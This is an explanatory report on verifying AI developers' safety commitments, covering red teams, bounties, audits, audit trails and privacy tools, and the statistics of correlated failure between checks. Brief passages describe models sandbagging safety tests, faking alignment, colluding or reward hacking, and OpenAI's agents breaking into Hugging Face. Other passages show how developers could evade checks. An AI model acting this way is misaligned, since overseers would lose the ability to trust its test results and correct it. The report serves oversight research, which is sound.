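# Combining bounties, red teams, audits, records and privacy tools to verify AI developers' commitments

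## What is a verifiable commitment, and what tools check one?

Companies that develop advanced AI systems make public promises, or commitments, about how they will build, test, protect and release them. These commitments matter most to people who cannot see inside the companies: customers, regulators, rival developers and anyone whom a dangerous system might harm. Five tools could help these people check whether a company keeps its commitments. An internal red team is a group of a developer's own staff who attack its systems to find flaws before others do. A bounty is a reward for outsiders who find and report a defined kind of flaw. In a third-party audit, an independent body with access to non-public information assesses a developer's claims or practices. An audit trail is a traceable record of how people built, tested and ran a system. Privacy-preserving techniques let someone check data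 or a model without seeing it in full. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) first described all five as parts of a single "toolbox".

### One promise, seen from outside

A promise by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, is a good test case because its terms are public. In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI commits not to deploy any model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the model's associated risks. In biology and chemistry, a model counts as High if it can give a "novice" (anyone with a basic technical background in the field) meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with the tools of 2021. OpenAI is concerned with harms on the scale of thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

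Before releasing a new model, OpenAI runs automated tests, which it describes as proxies for the capability, and compiles the results in a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reads the report and decides whether the model has crossed the threshold. If it has, a Safeguards Report must set out how the harm could occur, which protections address each route, how well those protections work and how much risk remains. The group judges whether the protections are enough and makes a recommendation, which the company's leadership can accept or reject under the oversight of a board committee. OpenAI publishes results for major releases but may redact or summarize them. It brings in outside testers only if it thinks a release warrants them and such testing is "available and feasible".

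For example, OpenAI wrote that it was treating GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as High capability in biology and deploying it with the safeguards it uses for other models in the GPT-5 family. That may well be true, but it is not enough for an outsider to conclude that OpenAI kept its promise. The framework attaches no number to "sufficiently minimized", so no particular test result would count as a breach. The people who judge the safeguards work for the company that wants to release the model, and the public sees only as much of their reasoning as the company publishes. OpenAI also reserves the right to adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a comparably dangerous system without similar ones, provided that it admits this publicly and stays more protective than the rival. A more basic problem, which Tang (2026) pointed out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*,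 is that no outsider can confirm that the system a lab tested is the system people are using, or that the transcript of the tests is complete.

Publishing more results makes a developer's claims only slightly easier for outsiders to verify. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for life-science research, covers eight biological evaluations and has sections on safeguards, but the company is still reporting on itself.

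The release of GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, also led to a dispute that outsiders could not settle. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had skipped the safeguards its framework required at that level against misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage. OpenAI replied that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the safeguards applied only where high cyber risk was combined with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

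Anyone can check half of this dispute by reading the framework. Its table uses the words "in conjunction with" when describing the risk. The list of required safeguards doesn't include that condition, though it ties these particular safeguards to large-scale internal deployment, so the text gives some support to both readings. The other half is whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. OpenAI said it did not, based on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement, but conceded that it had no definitive way to measure that ability. The Midas Project doubted OpenAI's conclusion because an earlier, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous tasks. Neither side had evidence that could persuade the other. The question also mattered legally, because California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them.

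OpenAI also decides when a threshold applies. In July 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that safety experts thought the company might already have passed the framework's higher "Critical" threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. According to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026), the company was rewriting the framework in August. OpenAI made its first Critical designation on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, for the cybersecurity abilities of a model named Astra. An outsider checking whether OpenAI kept its commitment therefore has to establish which version of the framework was in force at the time.

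### What makes a claim verifiable

In 2020, Brundage and colleagues defined verifiable claims as "falsifiable statements for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear" on how likely they are to be true. So it must be possible to say what would make the statement false, and someone must be able to get evidence about it. They wanted a looser standard than "formal verification" in computer science, which means a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification. Under their standard, confidence rises and falls with the evidence. Assurance is confidence justified by the evidence and by who produced it.

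Their sample claims range from checkable to nearly impossible to check. If a developer promises to follow the data protocols it has specified, an inspector can compare those protocols with its practice. A promise to act "in a way that aligns with society's interests" offers no such standard. OpenAI's biology promise falls in between. One could design an experiment around its references to the novice and the tools of 2021, but not around the word "sufficiently".

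The idea grew out of a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, AI companies and civil society groups discussed trust in AI development. During the writing that followed, the lead authors narrowed the subject from trust in general to claims that someone could check. By then, more than 80 organizations had published ethical principles for AI, but the principles were not binding and outsiders had few ways to tell whether developers followed them. The authors noted that air passengers rely on the technologies, norms, laws and institutions around a manufacturer rather than on its publicity about safety. They also worried that a developer who cannot tell whether its rivals are cutting corners has a reason to do the same. Many of the authors, including Brundage, worked at OpenAI, Google or other technology companies, so the toolbox is in part the industry's proposal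 for how others should check it.

To connect a broad claim to evidence, they borrowed the Claims, Arguments and Evidence framework from safety engineering, a common choice in aviation, nuclear power and defence. A claim is an assertion about a system. Evidence might be a test result or a record of the design process. An argument explains why this evidence bears on that claim. Broad claims break down into subclaims, and a claim that someone asserts without justification is an assumption. Treated this way, the biology promise becomes a list:

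- the tests measure the help a novice could get;
- the model OpenAI tested is the model it released;
- the safeguards hold against people who try to defeat them;
- the safeguards have been running since the day of release.

Anyone who takes OpenAI's word has accepted all four as assumptions.

Six years later, much of the groundwork is still missing. Cotra (2026), who writes about the risk of humans losing control of AI, worried in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature, because companies do not make structured, standardized claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify. Cotra added that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, which tests models for covert misbehaviour, sets out a design for outside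 evaluation that starts from the developer's safety claims and tries to verify or falsify them. The two positions are compatible, since an evaluator can refuse to begin until the developer makes a falsifiable claim, but none of the tools can compensate if the developer never makes one.

### The ten mechanisms

Brundage and colleagues proposed ten "mechanisms", their term for any process that generates evidence about behaviour. They grouped these into institutions, which shape people's incentives; software, which concerns particular AI systems; and hardware, the physical computing equipment.

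| Group | Mechanism | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions | Third-party auditing | Outsiders cannot verify claims about an opaque development process |
| Institutions | Red team exercises | Developers miss risks they did not anticipate |
| Institutions | Bias and safety bounties | Outsiders have little incentive, and no formal route, to report flaws |
| Institutions | Sharing of AI incidents | A company that discloses its failures alone bears the cost alone |
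| Software | Audit trails | Developers keep no traceable log of design, development and operation |
| Software | Interpretability | Nobody can see why a "black box" system behaves as it does |
| Software | Privacy-preserving machine learning | Developers lack the standards and skills to protect data and models verifiably |
| Hardware | Secure hardware for machine learning | Ordinary processors had secure enclaves; specialized AI chips did not |
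| Hardware | High-precision compute measurement | No standard exists for reporting how much computing power a project used |
| Hardware | Compute support for academia | Academics lack the computing power to test industry's claims |

The privacy-preserving techniques among the five tools draw on two rows of this table, the software methods and the secure hardware.

### What each of the five tools yields

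An internal red team adopts an attacker's mindset and methods. For the biology promise, its members would try to get forbidden help from the model, and their evidence would be a list of which attacks worked and which failed. Internal teams sometimes work with outsiders. In November 2026 OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which its own teams and researchers from Cathedral, a security firm, would use OpenAI's models to attack the company's defences. No red team can show that it has found every flaw. Brundage and colleagues saw a particular danger in teams from different companies pooling their methods, since they may then all overlook the same weakness and feel safe.

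With a bounty, the developer announces what kind of flaw it will pay for and how much, usually by severity, and people submit demonstrations of flaws they find. A demonstration can be very strong evidence against a claim. For example, one reproducible way around the biology safeguards refutes the claim that nobody can get around them. A lack of submissions is much harder to interpret, because the safeguards may be good or few people with the right skills may have looked. The 2020 paper raises the concern that the community of bounty hunters might be too small to give strong assurance. It also notes that submissions may stay private, in which case the public learns little unless the developer has clear rules for handling them.

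A third-party auditor examines information the public cannot see and reports an opinion on whether the developer's claims are accurate. The auditor might be a government-backed body with power to punish, or a private firm. Brundage has since co-founded AVERI, a research institute that promotes such audits, arguing that companies should not "check their own homework". Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes frontier AI auditing as rigorously checking whether developers' safety and security claims are true, and judging whether their systems and conduct meet applicable standards. Both tasks require "deep, secure access" to non-public information. How much an auditor can conclude depends on the depth of that access, which auditing proposals now grade in assurance levels.

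External auditing of AI developers is new but growing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, names four outside organizations that are to work inside the company: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that six companies have agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December. An audit covers past or present conduct, so it cannot show what a developer will do after the auditors leave. The auditors' opinion also covers only what they examined. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Testing only the final version of a model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

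Developers produce their own audit trails as they work. A trail may include code changes, logs of training runs, model outputs and the documents behind a decision. It is similar to an aircraft's flight data recorder. In the biology case, a good trail would let an investigator see which version of the model was tested and whether the Safety Advisory Group reached its view before the release. But a trail cannot show what nobody recorded, and a log with a missing week can look complete unless evidence from elsewhere reveals the gap. In 2020, AI also had no equivalent of IEC 61508, the functional safety standard that nuclear power and many other industries rely on.

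Privacy-preserving techniques include federated learning, which trains a model across many devices without moving the raw data off them, and differential privacy, which adds controlled noise to hide facts about individuals while preserving group patterns. To add such noise to a survey, each person can flip a coin and answer truthfully on heads. On tails, they flip again and let the second flip decide whether they say yes or no. A yes therefore doesn't reveal that person's true answer, but the surveyor can still estimate the share of people, *p*, who would truthfully say yes. The expected share of yes answers is *q* = *p*/2 + 1/4, so *p* = 2*q* − 1/2. If 40 percent answer yes, the estimate is 30 percent.

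Other privacy tools protect the model as well as the data. Encrypted computation runs a model on data that remain encrypted, which requires extra computing and communication. A trusted execution environment, or secure enclave, is a part of a processor that isolates a program and its data from the machine's owner. It often works with remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement about which software it is running and a remote party checks the signature. Attestation might address Tang's complaint, because a user could compare the model now serving answers with the one in the test report. Researchers have sometimes broken the hardware assumptions that this guarantee depends on. Even when those assumptions hold, a signature proves that a certain test ran on a certain model, but not whether the test was any good.

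### How the tools connect

Brundage and colleagues noted that some tools could be used to check the output of others. They suggested thinking of auditing as a "meta-mechanism", since an auditor could assess the quality of a company's red teaming as well as its systems. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar effort now under way, a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations to find out how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the way its work is scored. Brundage also mentions BenchRisk, a "benchmark for benchmarks" that auditors could use to vouch for the quality of a company's private tests without exposing the company's data.

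Audit trails give auditors records to examine. The 2020 paper predicted that they would be crucial for third-party audits. In an example from its section on computing power, an auditor who finds that a company had more computing power than it reported using on a project may uncover undisclosed work. Encrypted computation could also help by letting a developer share a sensitive model for audit more securely. Bounties invite outsiders to search for problems, as red teams do within the company.

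Most of these connections depend on the auditor, and the 2020 paper is at its most tentative on auditing. It acknowledges that nobody had yet established techniques or best practices for auditing AI systems, and it recommends only that a task force study how to conduct and pay for such audits. Specialists drafted the paper's sections separately, each making the case for one mechanism against one problem. They "strongly suspect" that some combination of the mechanisms is necessary for responsible AI development to flourish, but they did not test this, and nobody compared a developer under several checks with a developer under one. Their suspicion is based on precedent from aviation, finance and computer security, and on the reasonable thought that a complicated claim needs several kinds of evidence.

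### Limits the authors conceded

The 2020 report ends with three caveats, and the case of GPT-5.3-Codex illustrates each. One is that narrow claims are easier to verify than the general ones people care about. An auditor could confirm a model's score on a virology test within days, but even many confirmed scores do not by themselves show that the model is safe enough to release. That conclusion also requires an argument, which someone could dispute.

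A verifiable claim can still go unverified, because consumers, citizens and policymakers may never ask for it to be checked. Brundage and colleagues thought these groups should not bear the burden of asking. In February 2026, it was a watchdog group that questioned OpenAI's compliance, and the California Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

Finally, proving a claim false may change nothing. The people whom an AI system harms often lack the power to force a correction, and the paper concludes that regulation would have to supply some of the pressure. This is the most serious of the three problems for anyone who hopes to build assurance by adding tools, because better tools for finding broken promises don't help people who cannot act on the findings.

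### The 2021 restatement

Twelve of the 59 authors published a shorter version, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021), in the journal *Science* in December 2021. They cut the ten mechanisms to seven and dropped the hardware group. They also sorted the mechanisms by whom each one helps or motivates, instead of by what it is made of. Red teams, audit trails, interpretability and privacy-preserving machine learning help developers improve their own practice. Audits, bounties and incident sharing give outsiders a reason to examine developers and tell users what they find.

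The new arrangement makes the dependence on outsiders clearer, because a developer could adopt everything in the first set and the public would still have to take its word. Avin and colleagues therefore said more about what auditors need. Audits require good documentation from the developer, and they can use secure multi-party computation, a form of encrypted computation, to verify claims without direct access to sensitive information. Audits build trust only if people trust the auditors and a failed audit has meaningful consequences. That requires strong incentives to report accurately, which Avin and colleagues suggested reputation, government and civil society could help provide, and protection for auditors who raise concerns.

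## When do two checks give more assurance than one?

Brundage and colleagues suspected in 2020 that AI developers would need several tools at once, but they did not work out how much a second check adds to the first. That depends on whether the two checks address the same claim. Redundant checks address the same claim, so one may catch what the other misses. For example, two teams might separately try to get past a model's biology safeguards. Linked checks address different steps in one argument, and the conclusion holds only if every step does. A record of which model the two teams attacked, for example, cannot reveal a flaw they both missed, but without it nobody can tell whether their results apply to the model people are using.

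### Four links in one promise

Suppose a developer promises not to release a model that gives serious help with biological weapons unless its safeguards hold. An outsider can tell whether the developer has kept this promise only if at least four things are true.

| Link | Tools that can check it | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The tests were sound | Internal red teams and bounties look for flaws the tests missed; a third-party auditor reviews the test design | A dangerous model passes an easy test |
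| The records are complete | An auditor compares the audit trail with other evidence, such as the computing power used | Bad results never reach the people who decide |
| The tested model is the deployed one | Remote attestation from a trusted execution environment | The results describe a different model |
| The safeguards are still on | Attestation of the software now running; a standing bounty for getting past the safeguards | Users get the model without its protections |

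Some of these links are much easier to strengthen than others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers how countries could check evaluations of each other's models. It suggests that trusted execution environments could help confirm that the evaluators have the right model and keep the process secure for both sides, although existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. Making the tests themselves effective may be harder, because the science of evaluation is still at an early stage.

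Suppose that, after all the checks, the outsider has 90 percent confidence in each of the four links. If the links are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66. If we don't assume independence, the chance could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9. It is 0.6 if no two links ever fail together, because the four 0.1 chances of failure then add up to 0.4. It is 0.9 if all four links fail in exactly the same circumstances. Correlation helps here, since a company careless enough to break one link may well break the others too, and overlapping failures leave a higher chance that all four hold.

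Confidence in the whole argument can't exceed confidence in its weakest link. If the outsider has only 60 percent confidence in the tests, then perfect records and perfect attestation still leave the total at 60 percent. The argument depends on every link whether or not anyone checks it, so adding a check that strengthens a link raises the total rather than multiplying it by another number below one. Without attestation, the outsider might give the third link a probability of 0.6, for a total of 0.44 if the links are independent. Attestation that raises this link to 0.9 raises the total to 0.66.

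### Two checks on the same link

Redundant checks can strengthen a single link. Say that an internal red team misses 30 percent of the serious flaws in a model's safeguards, and a group of outside testers misses 40 percent. For a randomly chosen flaw, let *A* equal 1 if the red team misses it and 0 if the team finds it, and define *B* in the same way for the outside testers. Both groups miss the flaw when *A* × *B* equals 1. The definition of covariance then gives the joint miss rate:

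P(both miss) = P(red team misses) × P(outsiders miss) + Cov(*A*, *B*)

If the two groups miss flaws independently, the covariance is zero and both miss 0.30 × 0.40, or 12 percent, of flaws. If they tend to miss the same flaws, the covariance is positive. With a correlation of *r*, it equals *r* × √(0.30 × 0.70 × 0.40 × 0.60), so a correlation of 0.5 adds about 0.11 and raises the joint miss rate to about 23 percent. At worst, the outsiders miss everything the red team misses, so the joint miss rate is 30 percent and the second check adds nothing.

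The effect on confidence can be large. Suppose an outsider initially puts the chance of a serious flaw in the safeguards at 20 percent, and neither group raises false alarms. If the red team finds nothing, that chance falls to 7.0 percent. If the outside testers also find nothing, it falls to 2.9 percent if the groups are independent, but only to 5.5 percent if their correlation is 0.5.

Two teams can miss the same flaws without communicating. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, explained this with a model in which some flaws are harder to find than others. Suppose half of all flaws are easy and half are hard, and a team using a certain technique misses each easy flaw with probability 0.1 and each hard one with probability 0.5. The team's average miss rate is then 0.3. If two such teams' misses were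 independent, 9 percent of flaws would get past both. Instead, 1 percent of the easy flaws and 25 percent of the hard ones do, which averages to 13 percent. The extra 4 percentage points are the variance in miss probability across flaws. Because variance cannot be negative, repeating one technique never does better than it would if misses were independent.

Two different techniques can do better if each tends to find what the other misses. Littlewood and colleagues illustrated this with data from an experiment on railway signalling software. Computer science students looked for eight planted faults in each of two programs. The final data included 27 students who read the code and 36 who tested how the program behaved.

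| Share of faults missed | Program 1 | Program 2 |
|---|---|---|
| One code check | 41.2% | 44.0% |
| One round of testing | 47.2% | 49.3% |
| One of each, if independent | 19.4% | 21.7% |
| One of each, allowing for difficulty | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| Two code checks | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two rounds of testing | 28.2% | 32.9% |

In the second program, 94 percent of testers missed one fault that only 15 percent of code checkers missed, while 81 percent of checkers missed another that most testers found. Because the two techniques tended to miss different faults, combining them worked better than it would have if their misses were independent. In the first program, the techniques tended slightly to miss the same faults, but using one of each still worked better than using either twice. The evidence is limited because it covers only 16 faults, and the researchers calculated the combined rates from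 each fault's separate miss rates rather than observing pairs of people at work.

The paper also proves more generally that if two techniques are equally effective when each is used twice, using one of each is better than repeating either, unless exactly the same flaws are hard for both to find. A developer with a budget for two checks therefore has good reason to pair a red team with a different kind of audit instead of hiring a second red team that uses the same methods. But if one technique is much better than the other, repeating it can work better than using both. Littlewood and colleagues also distinguished between finding many faults and making a system more reliable, since a technique may find mostly faults that rarely cause trouble. For the biology promise, a check that finds one route to a usable weapon is worth more than one that finds a hundred harmless lapses.

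### Programs that failed together

Engineers had learned about correlated failure from N-version programming, an earlier attempt at redundancy. Several teams write programs from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the programs failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in 1986 in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities, who were told not to discuss the project with each other, wrote 27 versions of a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran each one on a million more and compared its answers with those of a trusted reference program.

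Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9 percent of the tests, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, about ten times the 126 or so expected if the programs had failed independently. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

Separating the teams geographically did not prevent this, because every shared fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities. Some programmers made the same mistakes in geometry. For instance, three points lie on a line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. Knight and Leveson believed their specification was not to blame, because they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They cautioned that their result came from one small program and might not apply to others. They also did not conclude that N-version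 programming was useless, since a system with more versions might still be reliable enough.

Some proponents of the technique criticized the experiment, and Knight and Leveson replied in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that these critics had made inaccurate statements about it. Forty years after the original, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students, in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They tried 69 combinations of agent software, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the initial tests. Two or more of these 48 failed together on 429 of a million tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

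The redundancy still helped a lot, but far less than it would have if the programs had failed independently. Ron and colleagues simulated a majority vote for every possible trio of the 48 programs. In the million tests, a single program failed 387 times on average and a trio 131 times. About two thirds of the trios never failed. Someone who assumed independence and multiplied the programs' failure rates would have expected the average trio to fail less than once.

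Unlike in the 1986 experiment, most of the errors in this one were traced to hard or ambiguous parts of the specification. In an AI audit, the definition of what the testers are looking for plays a similar role to the specification. If the red team, the bounty hunters and the auditor all use a definition of "serious help" that leaves out an important kind of help, none of them will report it, however different their methods are.

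Independence is also much harder to demonstrate for rare failures than for common ones. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argued that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent at the extremely low failure rates life-critical systems require. A catastrophe caused by AI would presumably be a rare failure of this kind. Testers can measure how often two checks miss the same ordinary flaws, but they would have to extrapolate from those results to flaws that could cause a catastrophe.

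### Arguments with two legs

Safety engineers also combine whole arguments. A multi-legged argument supports one claim with two or more separate lines of evidence, in the hope that a mistake in one will not affect the others. For instance, a British defence standard suggested combining a logical proof that software is correct with statistical testing. *Multi-Legged Arguments* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2003) examines how diversity affects confidence in such arguments. *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) works through an idealized example.

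Littlewood and Wright analyzed the claim that a safety system fails less than once per 1,000 times it is needed. One leg of the argument is 4,602 tests without a failure. It depends on the test oracle, which is whatever the testers use to decide whether an output is correct. The other leg is a verification that the system meets its specification, which depends on the specification being right. They represented an expert's beliefs about the claim and the evidence in a Bayesian network, a diagram of probabilities in which each item of evidence updates the rest, and calculated how much doubt about the claim remained.

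In one case, either leg alone left the expert with 12 percent doubt, while the two together left 4.5 percent. That is a large improvement, although multiplying the two doubts would have given 1.4 percent. The example is also favourable, because the expert thinks the oracle is less likely to be wrong if the specification is wrong (29 percent) than if the specification is right (62 percent). Reversing that relationship in the formula, with the same overall confidence in each, gives a combined doubt of about 9 percent. In another of the paper's examples, where errors in the specification and oracle tend to occur together, verification alone left 12 percent doubt and testing alone left 7.4 percent. Using both reduced the doubt only to 6.2 percent.

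Tests that find no failures can also lower confidence in a claim. In an example with only the testing leg, the expert begins 99.6 percent sure of the claim and expects the system to fail about four times in every 10,000 uses. That rate is well within the claim, but it should produce about seven failures in 17,921 tests, and the testers see none. The system may be better than the expert thought, or the oracle may be missing failures. The expert's estimate of the chance that the oracle is faulty rises from 0.6 percent to 47 percent. The expert believes that a faulty oracle usually means a faulty specification, and that a system built to a faulty specification is probably poor, so confidence in the claim falls to 66.8 percent.

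Adding a second leg can have a similar effect. If the expert believes that errors in the specification and the oracle almost always occur together, a successful verification slightly reduces the confidence gained from testing. Under the model's pessimistic assumption that any system will pass verification against a wrong specification, a pass is weak evidence that the specification is wrong. Littlewood and Wright suggested that such a strong correlation might be implausible and took no position on whether real experts would run into this problem.

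In AI testing, a spotless result needs an explanation. If a red team reports thousands of attempts to get forbidden biological help from a model and no successes, an auditor should ask whether the team's scoring would have recognized a success. Planting a few known flaws would help answer that, and would also show whether a second team judged results independently or used the first team's method.

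### Defence in depth for AI

AI companies often justify several imperfect protections by appealing to defence in depth, the principle that a system should stay safe even if some of its protections fail. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) reports that OpenAI lists this as a core principle of its approach to safety. Ten protections that each fail 10 percent of the time would all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent, but 10 percent of the time if they always failed in the same cases.

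To find out which of these extremes is closer to the truth, Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three of the techniques are easy to add to current systems. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's outputs and training rewards the better ones. The second technique uses feedback from an AI instead, and in the third a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. All three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, including sudden jumps in capability, models that pretend to be aligned and models that behave differently outside training. They differ only in that two are also vulnerable to AI systems colluding with each other. A company that used all three would therefore have far less protection than it would get from three techniques with different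 weaknesses.

Other pairs share fewer weaknesses. One technique has two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, and another changes the internal representations that drive a model's behaviour. The only condition on the list that clearly defeats both is dangerous generalization from training. But the paper stresses that these judgements are exploratory. Two techniques that share a weakness could fail together, but the shared weakness does not show how often they would. The analysis also covers ways of making models safe but not ways of evaluating them, so it does not show how much the weaknesses of an audit and a red team overlap.

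People increasingly use AI models to check AI, so the checking tools are developing a shared weakness. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) considers software that one family of models writes, protects and attacks. The chance that a flaw escapes is again a product plus a covariance, here between the builder's tendency to create a flaw and the tester's tendency to miss it. A model that does not recognize a certain pattern as a mistake may both write it and approve it. IEEE 1012, a standard for checking systems and software, calls for technical, managerial and financial independence from the developer, but two companies could meet all three requirements and still license the same model.

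Ghanem proposed measuring the problem by comparing how often a tester misses the builder's own flaws with how often it misses flaws planted by someone else. If it misses half of the builder's flaws and a quarter of the planted ones, the ratio is 2, and the tester is much less useful for checking this builder than its general record suggests. Some evidence suggests that such ratios will be high. Ghanem cites a study by Goel and colleagues, which found that different models' errors become more alike as the models become more capable. But nobody has yet measured whether builders, defenders and testers based on the same model all fail together, which Ghanem presents as a hypothesis.

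Models could also undermine tests in ways unrelated to their ability. For example, if a model covertly did worse work on safety testing, it could spoil every check that relied on it.

Using models from different companies helps only in part, because they are trained on much of the same public data. Some conventional tools avoid this problem. A proof checker, for example, is not prone to a language model's errors, though it can only prove properties that somebody has stated precisely. Human reviewers can also add independence, but they lose some of it if they read the machine's results before forming their own judgment. An auditor who wants to add to a red team's work would therefore do well to examine the model before reading the team's report.

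### Six layers for a treaty

A proposal for checking international agreements on AI shows what deliberate diversity might look like. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, asked how rival states could confirm that each was following rules on models developed or run with thousands of AI chips. The group, which includes Brundage, divided the task into four goals:

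- models and their outputs came from the process the state declared;
- the declared models, data and code have the required properties, such as passing a safety test;
- the state has accounted for all the computing done in its known data centres;
- the state has no hidden data centres.

A state could break the agreement by defeating any one of these goals. For each goal, the proposal offers six "largely independent" layers of verification. One uses security features built into the chips. Two attach external devices to the chips, one to intercept the data passing between them and the other to measure quantities such as power use. The last three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. In principle, a complete version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own.

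There is good reason to expect low correlation between some of these layers, because reaching a person who knows about a violation is very different from measuring a chip's power use. Others have more in common. Baker and colleagues note that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on how well accomplices can lie. A small, loyal and well-rehearsed team could defeat both. The two kinds of external device may both need trusted computers to analyse their data, which could be a shared point of failure.

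If each layer missed half of all violations, six independent layers would together miss only 1.6 percent. If the three that rely on people always failed together, the six would miss 6.3 percent. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured the real miss rates. The proposal rests on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and the authors' analysis. In 2025 many of the devices did not yet exist, and Baker and colleagues expected that states could get around the technical layers until much more research was done. States that wanted to begin verification quickly would therefore have had to rely mainly on the three human layers, which are the most obviously vulnerable to the same team of loyal conspirators.

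### When the developer knows the checks

The miss rates so far are averages over accidental flaws, but a developer with something to hide can choose the flaw. In the first railway program, code checking and testing together missed about 20 percent of faults on average. But 44 percent of the checkers and 92 percent of the testers missed one particular fault, so the combination would miss it about 41 percent of the time. Someone who knew these figures and wanted a fault to survive would choose that one, and the 20 percent average would then understate the risk.

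Introducing a check can change the activity it is meant to detect. Scher and Thiergart expected that, without restrictions, developers would train their largest models in a few large data centres. If an agreement banned such training, a state that wanted to cheat would probably spread the work across many smaller sites. An inspector who had estimated the chance of detection from the large sites would be far too confident.

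Developers can cause the same problem without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose a company runs a fixed set of biology tests, corrects every flaw they reveal and runs them again. The second run finds nothing, because any flaws left are ones the tests cannot detect. An outside evaluator who uses similar tests will also find nothing, even if many serious flaws remain. Training a model directly on the kinds of question evaluators ask has a similar effect, since the model may improve more on those questions than in general.

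Shared models make deliberate evasion easier still. Ghanem points out that an attack designed to fool one model often works on others with a similar structure, so a developer that learned to fool its own tester might also fool the auditor's. When checks depend on each other, a developer that wants to cheat needs to defeat only one and will look for the easiest. If it can switch off the safeguards unnoticed after attestation, the original tests offer no protection, however sound they were.

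Auditors can recover some of the lost certainty by choosing at random what to examine. If an auditor inspects a random tenth of a company's many training runs, the auditor has a 10 percent chance of inspecting a run that contains a violation, whichever run the company chooses for it. If the violation requires ten runs, the auditor has about a 65 percent chance of inspecting at least one of them. Studying the auditor's past choices would not help the company avoid inspection. The company could still avoid it by leaving runs out of its records, so these figures assume that the records are complete.

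## Do bounties, red teams and outside testers find different flaws?

A second group of testers adds assurance only if it finds flaws the first group missed. The best evidence on how often that happens comes from software security, where researchers have run several techniques on the same program and compared the results flaw by flaw. AI developers have also let different groups attack their safeguards, but they usually changed the system, the questions or the rewards between groups.

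### Four techniques on the same software

Austin's *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems* (2011) compares four techniques for finding flaws in Tolven eCHR and OpenEMR, two programs that store patient records in the United States. Two of the techniques are manual. In exploratory testing, people attack the running software however their experience suggests, much as a red team or a bounty hunter would. In systematic testing, they follow a written plan of 137 tests. The other two techniques are automated. An attack tool probes the running software, and a static analysis tool reads the source code. The table shows how many flaws each technique found after Austin removed the false alarms.

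| Technique | Tolven eCHR | OpenEMR |
|---|---|---|
| Exploratory testing | 0 | 12 |
| Systematic testing | 37 | 63 |
| Attack tool | 22 | 710 |
| Static analysis | 50 | 1,321 |

Static analysis found few of the same flaws as the other methods. Of the 1,371 flaws it found, exploratory testing also found 5, the attack tool 5 and systematic testing 6. Static analysis missed 7 of the 12 flaws that exploratory testing found and 94 of the 100 that systematic testing found. Sixty-six of those 94 concerned the programs' audit records, and finding them required testing the whole system.

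Exploratory and systematic testing clearly had a much larger overlap. Austin wrote that systematic testing found every flaw that exploratory testing had found in OpenEMR. It must have missed at least one, because the thesis credits exploratory testing with two SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker tamper with a database, and systematic testing with only one. Even together, the four techniques missed several flaws in Tolven eCHR that two students in a security class found.

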